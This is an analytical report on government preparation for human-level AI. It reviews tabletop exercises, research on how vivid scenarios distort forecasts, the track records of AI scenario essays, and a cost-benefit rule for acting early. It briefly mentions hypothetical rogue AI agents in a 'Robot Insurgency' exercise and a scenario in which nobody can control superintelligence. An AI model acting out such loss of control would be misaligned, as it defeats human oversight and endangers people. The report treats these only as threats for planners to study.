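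Groups outside government would also respond. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) used five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research to work out what they could do. For instance, insurers and large customers could make safety a condition of doing business with an AI developer, and employers and unions could plan for retraining. Most of this would have to start before the crisis, since an insurer can't rewrite its contracts in a week. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were preparing in case the public turned against them.

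### The same exercise in Europe and Canada

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

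The officials had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they had to depend on the developer's account of its risks. They also had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so anyone could download and run it. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use.

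On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. It was more like a seminar than a crisis, and about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the participants considered five possible situations in 2030, which differed in how capable AI was, how well people could control it and how many developers were in the lead.

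| Situation in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI has stalled near its current level but is easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defenses |
| AI is advanced but short of AGI, and users can mostly control it | Economic upheaval, with people gradually losing their say in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more developers have superintelligence they can control | Very fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
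| One developer has superintelligence it can control | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure it serves humanity |
| Nobody can control superintelligence | The end of humanity | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

RAND's players had to give immediate advice on a single crisis, while the Ottawa participants could compare situations and look for policies that suited several of them. International cooperation appears in all three rows on superintelligence, but each situation requires a different agreement. For example, an arms-control treaty between two AI powers would not restrain a single dominant one.

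One Ottawa recommendation was to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. This went much further than anything RAND's players are reported to have agreed on in Two Moonshots. The difference may come partly from the setting. The RAND players had a rival 12 months from its goal and were advising the president of a country that could win. The Ottawa participants had five years to work with, in a country with little chance of winning such a race but a strong interest in how it ended. CIGI's organizers also chose scenarios to illustrate neglected dangers and sent out a background paper beforehand, so it isn't surprising that the workshop ended with a call to take those dangers seriously.

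### What the players' advice is worth

These games are best at finding gaps. If a dozen experienced people can't say who in government would test a company's claim to have built AGI, the government probably has no office for this, or has one so obscure that nobody would call it in an emergency. A few phone calls the next day can check which is true. As with Beck's thought experiments, one run can be enough to refute the belief that a government is ready.

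The same gap appeared in games with different plots. American players judging a claim of AGI and European officials judging a model's risks both lacked a way to test for themselves what a developer told them. RAND staff helped design both exercises, so the results aren't fully independent, but others can verify that the gap exists.

Games can't show how likely a crisis is, however many times they are run, because the designers choose the crisis. They also don't establish how real officials would behave. In the four Robot Insurgency groups that Smith and colleagues describe, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff, and nine of the 12 players in the third group were junior analysts. Even former cabinet officials act differently in a game than in a real crisis, because nobody will die, no company is lobbying them and the president isn't calling.

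Wish lists from games also tend to be long because players don't have to choose among the items or fund them. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for secure communications, backup systems, better analysis and several new plans. Smith and colleagues proposed a good way to test such requests, which was to run the scenario again and give players some of what they had asked for. If a group that could trace the attack quickly still gave confused advice, better tracing would be less useful than the first groups thought.

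### June 2026

A government may well take its first drastic step on powerful AI before people are arguing about whether AGI has arrived. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare recounted the episode that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The withdrawal came nearly three months before anyone at OpenAI or Nvidia used the launch of Astra to announce the AGI era.

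The episode suggests that players may be wrong about which powers the government lacks. Officials found a tool in export law, which Congress hadn't written for this purpose. When players say that the government has no authority to act, they may simply not have thought of the right statute. A lawyer should review any list of missing powers before a government asks for new ones.

In Two Moonshots, players often wanted to help American AI companies with money, energy and data. The actual US government stopped Anthropic, one of the leading companies, from offering its best products for 19 days. This doesn't prove the players wrong, because the situations were different. Anthropic wasn't asking for support, and no Chinese deadline had just come to light. But anyone who had treated the players' advice as a forecast of American policy would have been surprised by the restriction.

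Amodei has since argued in a policy essay that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved that AI models are now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". If that is right, governments will keep wanting some control over such models. In June they could get it because one identifiable American company ran the models and could switch them off. Export controls would have been no use against the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency, and of little use once people had downloaded the open model in the European exercise.

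The policy also developed through an incident, much as Smith and colleagues had expected. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice, although no law had created one.

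Officials also had to decide when to allow the models back into use. A two-turn game usually ends while the emergency is getting worse, so players may spend two hours choosing restrictions without having to say under what conditions they would lift them.

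## Do vivid scenarios inform or mislead?

A player who spends two hours handling an invented robot insurgency may go home thinking a real one is more likely, even though the game contained no evidence about that. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. More recently, people have compared two detailed AI scenarios with what happened.

### Imagining an event makes people expect it

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reported two experiments with undergraduates. In the first, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted a major bowl invitation,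 but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ.

Carroll also asked some students to explain how the imagined event would come about, but this had no further effect. He concluded that events seem more likely when they are easier to picture. People who find an AI scenario convincing may therefore think the reasoning persuaded them when just picturing it would have been enough.

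Adding detail can have a similar effect. A story in which two things happen can't be more probable than either one alone, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that even professional forecasters lose sight of this. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Tversky and Kahneman ran a similar test about oil with the forecasters, and one about a flood with 245 students. These are the average estimates (geometric means):

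| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Event alone | Event and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes it | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a break in relations, and that high conditional probability raised people's estimates that both would happen. A scenario about human-level AI can lead readers to make the same mistake. If it shows that mass unemployment would probably follow the arrival of such AI, readers may become more confident that both will happen.

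Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years, found that imagining many futures can make all of them seem more likely. Collins describes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* how Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of a Quebec independence referendum. Their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When Tetlock divided the possibilities into many narrower scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average.

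The total was 209% for the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds readily. They had been better forecasters than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. According to Econlib (2006), foxes who specialized in the topic made the largest errors, and the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

Collins reports that scaling the numbers back to 100% still left the foxes only about as accurate as the hedgehogs. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada will break up. She then considers eight ways it could break up, giving each 15%, and two ways it could hold together, giving each 40%. The total is 200%, so she halves everything and ends up with a 60% chance of a breakup. Her estimate has tripled because the list included more ways for Canada to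 break up than to hold together.

### Why scenarios can also make people less certain

Companies that use scenarios usually hope to make their managers less sure of themselves, and there is some evidence that this works. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and they put wider ranges around their estimates after using scenarios. *Managing Overconfidence*, an article he co-wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites an earlier test in which building scenarios widened people's 90% confidence ranges by 30% on average.

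Wider ranges usually help, because most people's are much too narrow. In one test in the same article, managers' 90% ranges missed the right answer 48% of the time, and 61% if they had given a best guess first. But stretching ranges by 30% corrects only part of the problem. If someone's ranges contain the answer half the time and their errors follow a bell curve, the stretched ranges would contain it about 62% of the time. To reach 90%, the ranges would need to be about 2.4 times as wide as the originals.

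Schoemaker's results and Tetlock's probably have the same cause. Someone who imagines an extreme outcome finds it more plausible. If they give a range, they extend it to include that outcome, which helps if the range was too narrow. If they give a separate probability for each outcome, they raise one after another until the total exceeds 100%. Schoemaker thought that scenarios work by using one set of biases to counteract another. This would explain why Tetlock's foxes did so badly, since they had less overconfidence to correct.

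In an experiment reported in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), psychology undergraduates made forecasts covering five decades, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out that Schoemaker had no control group and that his students knew more about what they were forecasting. A scenario may give someone who knows little about a subject their only reasons for a forecast, and so make them feel better informed than they are. Most readers of AI scenarios are probably closer to the psychology students than to managers forecasting their own market share.

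Phadnis and colleagues tested experts on real decisions in day-long workshops for American transport agencies, where shippers, carriers and planners assessed proposed roads, railways and ports. In a workshop at an ocean port, the experts changed almost 70% of their judgments after considering several scenarios, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. These workshops had no control group either, so discussion alone could have changed some minds.

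### Five likely steps and one unlikely story

Suppose that a scenario has five steps, and that each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Each step is more likely than not, but events have an 83% chance of departing from the story somewhere. With ten such steps, the whole story has about a 3% chance of coming true.

A critic can misuse this calculation by dividing a story into many steps and estimating each one as if the earlier ones hadn't happened, which makes the answer too low. AI that does most AI research may seem unlikely today, but would seem much more likely in a world where AI already did all the programming.

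A low probability for the story also doesn't imply a low probability for its general conclusion. Let C be the conclusion that powerful AI catches governments unprepared, and suppose that the five-step story ends this way. Then:

P(C) = P(story) + P(C | the story fails) × P(the story fails)

If C also happens in half of the futures where the story fails, its probability is 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.83, or about 58%. If C happens in only a tenth of them, its probability is about 25%. The probability of C therefore depends mostly on futures the author never described. Showing that step three is wrong refutes the story but may barely change the probability of C.

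Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who use scenarios to judge two equally probable outcomes tend to rate the one that requires a series of likely steps as more probable than the one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Their example of the first was a plan succeeding, and of the second, a careful plan failing. A vivid scenario could therefore lead a reader to overestimate the chance that events will unfold as described, and to underestimate the chance that they will reach the same conclusion by any route.

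### How "What 2026 Looks Like" turned out

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before the launch of ChatGPT. He described one possible version of each year from 2022 through 2026 and tried to make it as realistic as he could. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded the 35 predictions for the first three years:

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
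|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on those for the year before. The grader's totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, contain an addition error.

Kokotajlo's correct predictions about the AI industry impressed the grader most. He wrote that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover their training costs within a year or so, and that by 2024 the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* also judged the essay's forecast of the overall pace of progress to be accurate.

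The essay did less well on social effects. It gave a large role to AI-driven propaganda, but Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, quotes a co-author of *AI 2027* as acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared". The essay could draw on trends in computing power and spending, but there was no comparable trend for how people would react to machine-written persuasion.

Other assessments are more enthusiastic and less systematic. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who didn't notice the date could mistake the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he isn't an independent judge.

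Nineteen correct predictions out of 35 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Tetlock found that simple formulas extending the recent past beat his experts, so a fair test would compare Kokotajlo's predictions with ones made by extending the trends of 2021. People also discuss this essay because it turned out well. If a hundred people had written similar essays in 2021, the best would look impressive even if none of the writers had any skill.

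### How "AI 2027" has turned out so far

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is more exact and therefore easier to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland report that the things they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a milestone the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months.

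The average combines quite different results. The AI Futures Project found computing power mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run. Its best guess, though it was very unsure, was that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, from February 2025. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders later wrote that revenue was ahead of the scenario and company valuations were about on track. The score was very low for how much AI was speeding up AI research. The grader attributed this mostly to the authors having lowered their estimate of the speed-up, and much less to the speed-up growing too slowly.

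The scenario was therefore right about the direction of AI capabilities in 2025 and too early on dates. Its accuracy on politics and society is harder to judge. Kokotajlo and Lifland scored the numerical predictions but only commented on the qualitative passages, as one reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted. The scenario's boldest political claims are set in 2027 or later, so nobody can grade them yet.

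Authors may be generous when they grade their own predictions, although these two reported that events were running behind their scenario. They have also kept revising their forecasts. The AI Futures Project published an improved model of AI timelines in December 2025 and a post correcting misunderstandings about its changing forecasts in January 2026. The 2027 date that Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026 for AI that can replace a company's researchers is close to the scenario's original schedule, but it is still a forecast and shouldn't count as a correct prediction.

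The forecasters whose research supported *AI 2027* disagreed about the dates from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a group that helped write the timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman AI programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought. A story has to put each event on one date, so someone who read only the story wouldn't have known about the disagreement.

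### Can a scenario change what it describes?

A widely read scenario may change the future it describes. An official who reads that a rival country is about to build superintelligence may speed up her own country's program, making an AI race more likely. Another official may respond by asking for stricter safety rules. Either response makes it harder to judge how accurate the scenario was, because it can look wrong after helping to prevent a disaster or right after helping to provoke a race.

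Experiments suggest that imagining something can change what people do. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when offered it. Phadnis and colleagues found an effect on investment advice. After working through a single scenario at the port, experts who changed their minds about an investment became more favorable to it 63% of the time if it would be useful in that scenario, and less favorable 69% of the time if it would be wasteful. By analogy, officials who study only a race with China may come to prefer investments useful in a race.

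Kokotajlo's essay changed his own career. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, and limits on what he could say publicly there kept him from publishing the promised sequel. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce one. This shows that people inside an AI company took the scenario seriously, but not that the company built AI faster or more carefully because of it.

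AI companies were already racing when *AI 2027* appeared, so researchers can't tell from later events alone how it affected the race. An experiment could measure part of the effect. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. Researchers could give each ending to a random half of a group of officials, then ask them all how they would respond to the same crisis. This would measure changes in the officials' advice, but not in what governments do.

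### Practices that reduce the distortion

Considering several contrasting scenarios seems to make people's choices more flexible, even if it doesn't make them less confident. In another of their workshops, Phadnis and colleagues asked experts to choose between committing to specific projects and investing more flexibly. The share of choices favoring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after the experts considered several scenarios. A government planning for AI might similarly fund a team that can test any company's models instead of committing all its money to one response.

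However, pairing a best case with a worst case can backfire. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who saw a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts from the original one and were more confident in them. Planners might avoid this by using scenarios that differ in kind but aren't opposites, such as a fast breakthrough by one company and a slow spread of many specialized systems.

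People also forget about futures that aren't on the list. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a study in which hospitality managers looked at a diagram of reasons a restaurant might fail. They gave "all other" causes a 7% share of the risk, when these accounted for 54%. The error shrank as managers added causes of their own, and disappeared once they had added six. A workshop on human-level AI could ask participants to add scenarios before they judge the ones provided.

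Authors should state their assumptions, as in any hypothetical argument, and readers should look for the main reason a conclusion might be wrong. In an experiment at a large company, managers who simply answered a financial question were right 54% of the time but were 72% confident on average. Those who first had to think of one reason they might be wrong were right 62% of the time and 73% confident, which reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 18 points to 11.

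To keep probabilities separate from the story, it also helps to ask for them before anyone reads it and again afterwards, and to check that the probabilities of the alternatives add up to 100%. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to no training or to about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures but warned them about giving probabilities that total more than 100%. The probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

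Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. For people working alone, the average error score in the first week of a question was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Tetlock was one of the researchers, and the result suggests that the damage he had seen in the Canadian exercise can be avoided.

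Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which people forecast AI progress without a story attached. Epoch AI says the survey helps track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. People can enter forecasts whether they find that story gripping or absurd, and a year later they can see whose were closer.

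## Is it worth planning for an arrival whose likelihood is disputed?

Governments have to write budgets before anyone knows which forecasts were more accurate. In November 2026, well-informed people looking at the same evidence disagreed about whether AI would be able to do all office work within 14 months. A finance minister can't settle that argument, but she may not need to, because for many decisions the best choice is the same across a wide range of probabilities.

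### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of the disagreement comes from undefined terms. On October 8, the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that this prediction has no definition. Benaich grades himself fairly strictly. He grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, and he counted only two of his previous ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But he can't grade "AGI 2027" this way because it states no conditions.

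Definitions have moved survey medians by decades, but they can't explain the widest gap in the 2026 forecasts. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028, if developers didn't deliberately slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel about an easier target, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work. Besides the 80% chance of this before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that, if it does happen, it will happen by 2039:

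0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039

This figure is rough because it combines two medians. The panel's AI also had to be on sale at a limited price, and panelists might take a while to agree that it existed. Still, different definitions can't fully explain the difference in dates, because the easier target has a much later date.

The panel answered in the spring, six months before METR's report on Anthropic, but people who had read the report still disagreed. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) used the same milestones as Lifland and colleagues and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that METR had measured progress in automating AI research, which shows little about how quickly automated researchers could master other fields, because they might need data from those fields that is slow to collect.

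Tadepalli also thought people had overestimated how much AI was helping. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. He calculated that even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was to give up 40% of their headcount, which implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. That comparison was with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so it understates the total gain. Neither number seems reliable enough to establish how much AI helps.

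Experts can disagree widely even about a question with a clear answer. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter said 30%. An AI from OpenAI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

The forecasters who expect human-level AI soonest have also changed their minds repeatedly. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, that median was only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo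 and Halstead, 2026). Three months later, the group expected AI to be able to replace the researchers too in 2027. These are different milestones, and it is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes. But a ministry that tied its plans to the most recent forecast would have had to rewrite them several times in about a year.

People also disagree about what would follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute study brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried participants answered 20% and the skeptics 0.12%.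 A better estimate of the arrival date would therefore leave much of the argument about policy unsettled.

### A rule for acting now

A simple rule shows which of these disagreements matter to a decision. Acting now is worthwhile if:

p × (1 − w) × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that human-level AI arrives in the period the plan covers, and w is the chance of enough warning to act later if it does. L is the loss from an arrival without preparation, r is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure. The rule includes 1 − w because a government that gets enough warning can take the measure then.

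Suppose that a government could spend $1 billion on a benefits system able to handle mass unemployment. It thinks that AI has a 10% chance of arriving, with an 80% chance of enough warning to build the system later. Arrival without preparation would cost $1,000 billion, and the system would prevent 10% of that:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 × $1,000 billion = $2 billion

The expected benefit is twice the cost, so the government should build the system now. If the chance of enough warning is 95%, the expected benefit falls to $0.5 billion and the government should wait. The chance of arrival is the same in both cases, so two officials who agree on it can still disagree about whether to build now or wait.

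The rule also gives the probability at which a measure breaks even:

p = C ÷ ((1 − w) × r × L) = 1 ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 × 1,000) = 5%

The officials then have to agree only on whether the chance is above or below 5%, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

Suppose that one camp puts the chance of arrival at 1% and another at 20%. The table applies the rule to four measures, using invented numbers and the same $1,000 billion loss. The chance of warning varies because some measures take longer than others. Officials can draw up a contact list in a week, but building a team of skilled testers takes years.

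| Measure | Share of loss prevented | Chance of enough warning | Cost ($ billion) | Benefit if p = 1% | Benefit if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts at AI companies | 1% | 95% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| A government team that tests AI models | 5% | 70% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 3 |
| A benefits system for mass unemployment | 10% | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Retraining all office workers for manual jobs | 10% | 90% | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

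One camp puts the likelihood of a sudden arrival at 1% and the other at 20%, but they disagree about only one measure, the benefits system, because it is the only one that breaks even at a likelihood between those figures. Both camps should want the contacts and the testing team and reject retraining everybody.

If the government has already set a fixed budget for AI preparation, the dispute matters even less. Every measure in the table has the same p and L, so their ranking by benefit per dollar depends only on (1 − w) × r ÷ C. The two camps could disagree about how large the budget should be and still fund the measures in the same order.

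### What the rule leaves out

The rule slightly overstates the cost of acting now, because a government that waits may have to pay later anyway. If AI arrives with enough warning, which has probability p × w, the government will take the measure then. The extra cost of acting now is therefore:

C × (1 − p × w) = $1 billion × (1 − 0.08) = $0.92 billion

This correction is small unless arrival is likely. A larger omission is the measure's value if human-level AI never comes. A benefits system that can enroll millions of people quickly would also help in an ordinary recession. If that is worth $0.9 billion, the total benefit at p = 1% is $1.1 billion, and even the skeptical camp should support building it.

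Other omissions make early action look too good. The rule assumes that a measure costs the same whenever AI arrives, but maintenance adds to the cost each year. A benefits system that costs $1 billion to build and $100 million a year to maintain will have cost $3.4 billion by 2050. The rule also ignores overlap between measures. Two measures that would each prevent 60% of the loss can't together prevent 120% of it. Finally, the rule leaves out the harm that some measures could do, for example by leaving one company in control of the technology.

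The hardest number to estimate may be w, because a warning helps only if people act on it. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A forecaster who is 80% sure of visible signs might be only 50% sure that a government would respond in time. Using 50% instead of 80% for w in the example would raise the benefit of acting now from $2 billion to $5 billion.

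### Why surprise matters so much

Katja Grace and Holden Karnofsky have both argued that early effort matters most if AI arrives by surprise. Grace reasoned that if human-level AI approaches visibly for years, many people will see it coming, and somebody will probably do the most important work. Anyone who starts much earlier may only replace one of those people, or may fail because it isn't clear yet what needs doing. In that case, early workers should choose projects that take a long time, such as building institutions or finding ways to get a clearer warning. If AI arrives by surprise, however, only people who were already worried will have prepared, so they should work directly on the most urgent problems.

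Karnofsky added that the sooner AI arrives, the more likely it is to take the world by surprise. People who are paying attention now would then have an unusually large influence on what happens.

The rule reflects this argument. In the first example, the chance of an arrival without enough warning is only 2% (10% × 20%), but the entire $2 billion benefit comes from that case. A planner can therefore expect enough warning and still sensibly plan for an arrival without it.

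One weakness of this argument, which Grace partly anticipated, is that preparation may also work less well if the arrival is a surprise. People preparing for a surprise won't know how the AI will work, who will own it or what it will cost. If the benefits system then prevented only 4% of the loss instead of 10%, its expected benefit would fall to $0.8 billion and no longer cover its cost.

Far more people are also paying attention to AGI now. RAND has simulated its arrival with officials hundreds of times, and AI companies discuss it when they launch products. Someone who starts preparing for a well-known scenario now adds less than the first few people did. The argument for planning is stronger for surprises that most planners ignore, such as Steven Byrnes's scenario in which a small team could train a new kind of AI on ten chips.

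Grace also concluded that it might be better to study how surprising AI will be than to act on present knowledge. She thought that less than a year of one person's work could clarify several of the relevant questions, though she didn't consider her case conclusive. The example gives her some support. Suppose the government thinks the chance of enough warning is equally likely to be 80% or 95%. If it builds the benefits system without finding out which, the average benefit is $1.25 billion, for a net gain of $0.25 billion. If it finds out first, it will build the system only when the chance is 80%, for a net gain of $1 billion half the time, or $0.5 billion on average. Finding out is worth up to $250 million, which would pay for many researchers. Real research would be worth less because its answer would be less certain.

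### Can a huge loss justify anything?

The obvious objection to a rule like this is that L can be as large as anyone likes. If the chance of arrival in the first example were one in a million instead of 10%, the benefits would still be $2 billion if the loss were 100,000 times as large. People who count all the generations that human extinction would prevent can easily reach a loss that large. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing that the case for preparing early "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending if taken to extremes".

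Most of the current dispute is about larger probabilities than these. The expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Even the skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, or about one in 830, and people routinely insure themselves against less likely events.

The calculation also goes wrong if someone increases the loss without reconsidering how much of it the measure would prevent. A benefits system might prevent a tenth of the damage from mass unemployment, but it would hardly reduce the risk of extinction. Anyone who includes extinction in L has to explain how the measure would prevent it and choose r accordingly. For many proposals, nobody can do this with any confidence.

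Measures can also carry a tiny chance of causing disaster. A crash program to build AGI before a rival might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also provoke a war. If both probabilities are around one in a million, the planner is comparing two enormous numbers, each of which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The objection is right about such cases, and the rule gives no useful guidance. But the objection doesn't count against the testing team in the table, which was worth paying for at p = 1% and with a loss of a size that finance ministries can imagine.

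### Treating AGI like a war or an attack

Defense planners can decide how to respond to a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. In their April 2026 report, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. Agencies would choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would find the government unprepared, then work out responses to each. The scenarios should include AGI arriving within a few years. Planners would use forecasts to decide which situations to prepare for, without having to assume that the predicted dates are right.

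Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, support this approach with recent history. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad, but the attacks of September 11 reversed that. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia, which then invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those forces might take. AI could be even more disruptive, so Chorev and Predd want officials to be ready to adapt, whether or not those officials expect much from AI.

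Their examples show that it is unwise to rely on a likely future. But all three are crises that happened, so they don't show how often similar forces led to no crisis, or what it would have cost to prepare for every one. "The worst" can also mean different things. The United States should speed up if the worst case is China building AGI first, but slow down if the worst case is losing control of AI. Players in RAND's games were divided over this, so telling them to assume the worst wouldn't have helped.

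The comparison with defense is also limited, because a war plan mostly assigns forces that already exist and so takes few resources to write. AGI has no such standing force, so a plan for a testing team to examine the model within 48 hours is worth little until somebody has hired the team.

Sarma and colleagues also want planners to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Two of their examples are AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume AGI is decades away. But Sarma and colleagues warn against making such signs "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because nobody can specify the right threshold or response years ahead.

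This compromise is sensible, but if a trigger only leads to a review, officials can hold the review and change nothing. Some triggers are also hard to measure, because only the AI companies know what share of their research is automated, and they can keep the evidence confidential, as Anthropic did. A government could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance who must supply the data, who must decide and by what date.

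The best time to act also varies by policy. Sarma and colleagues advise basing security measures on what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait for signs such as job losses or falling pay, but work on the systems that deliver it has to start earlier, because passing laws and setting up programs takes years.

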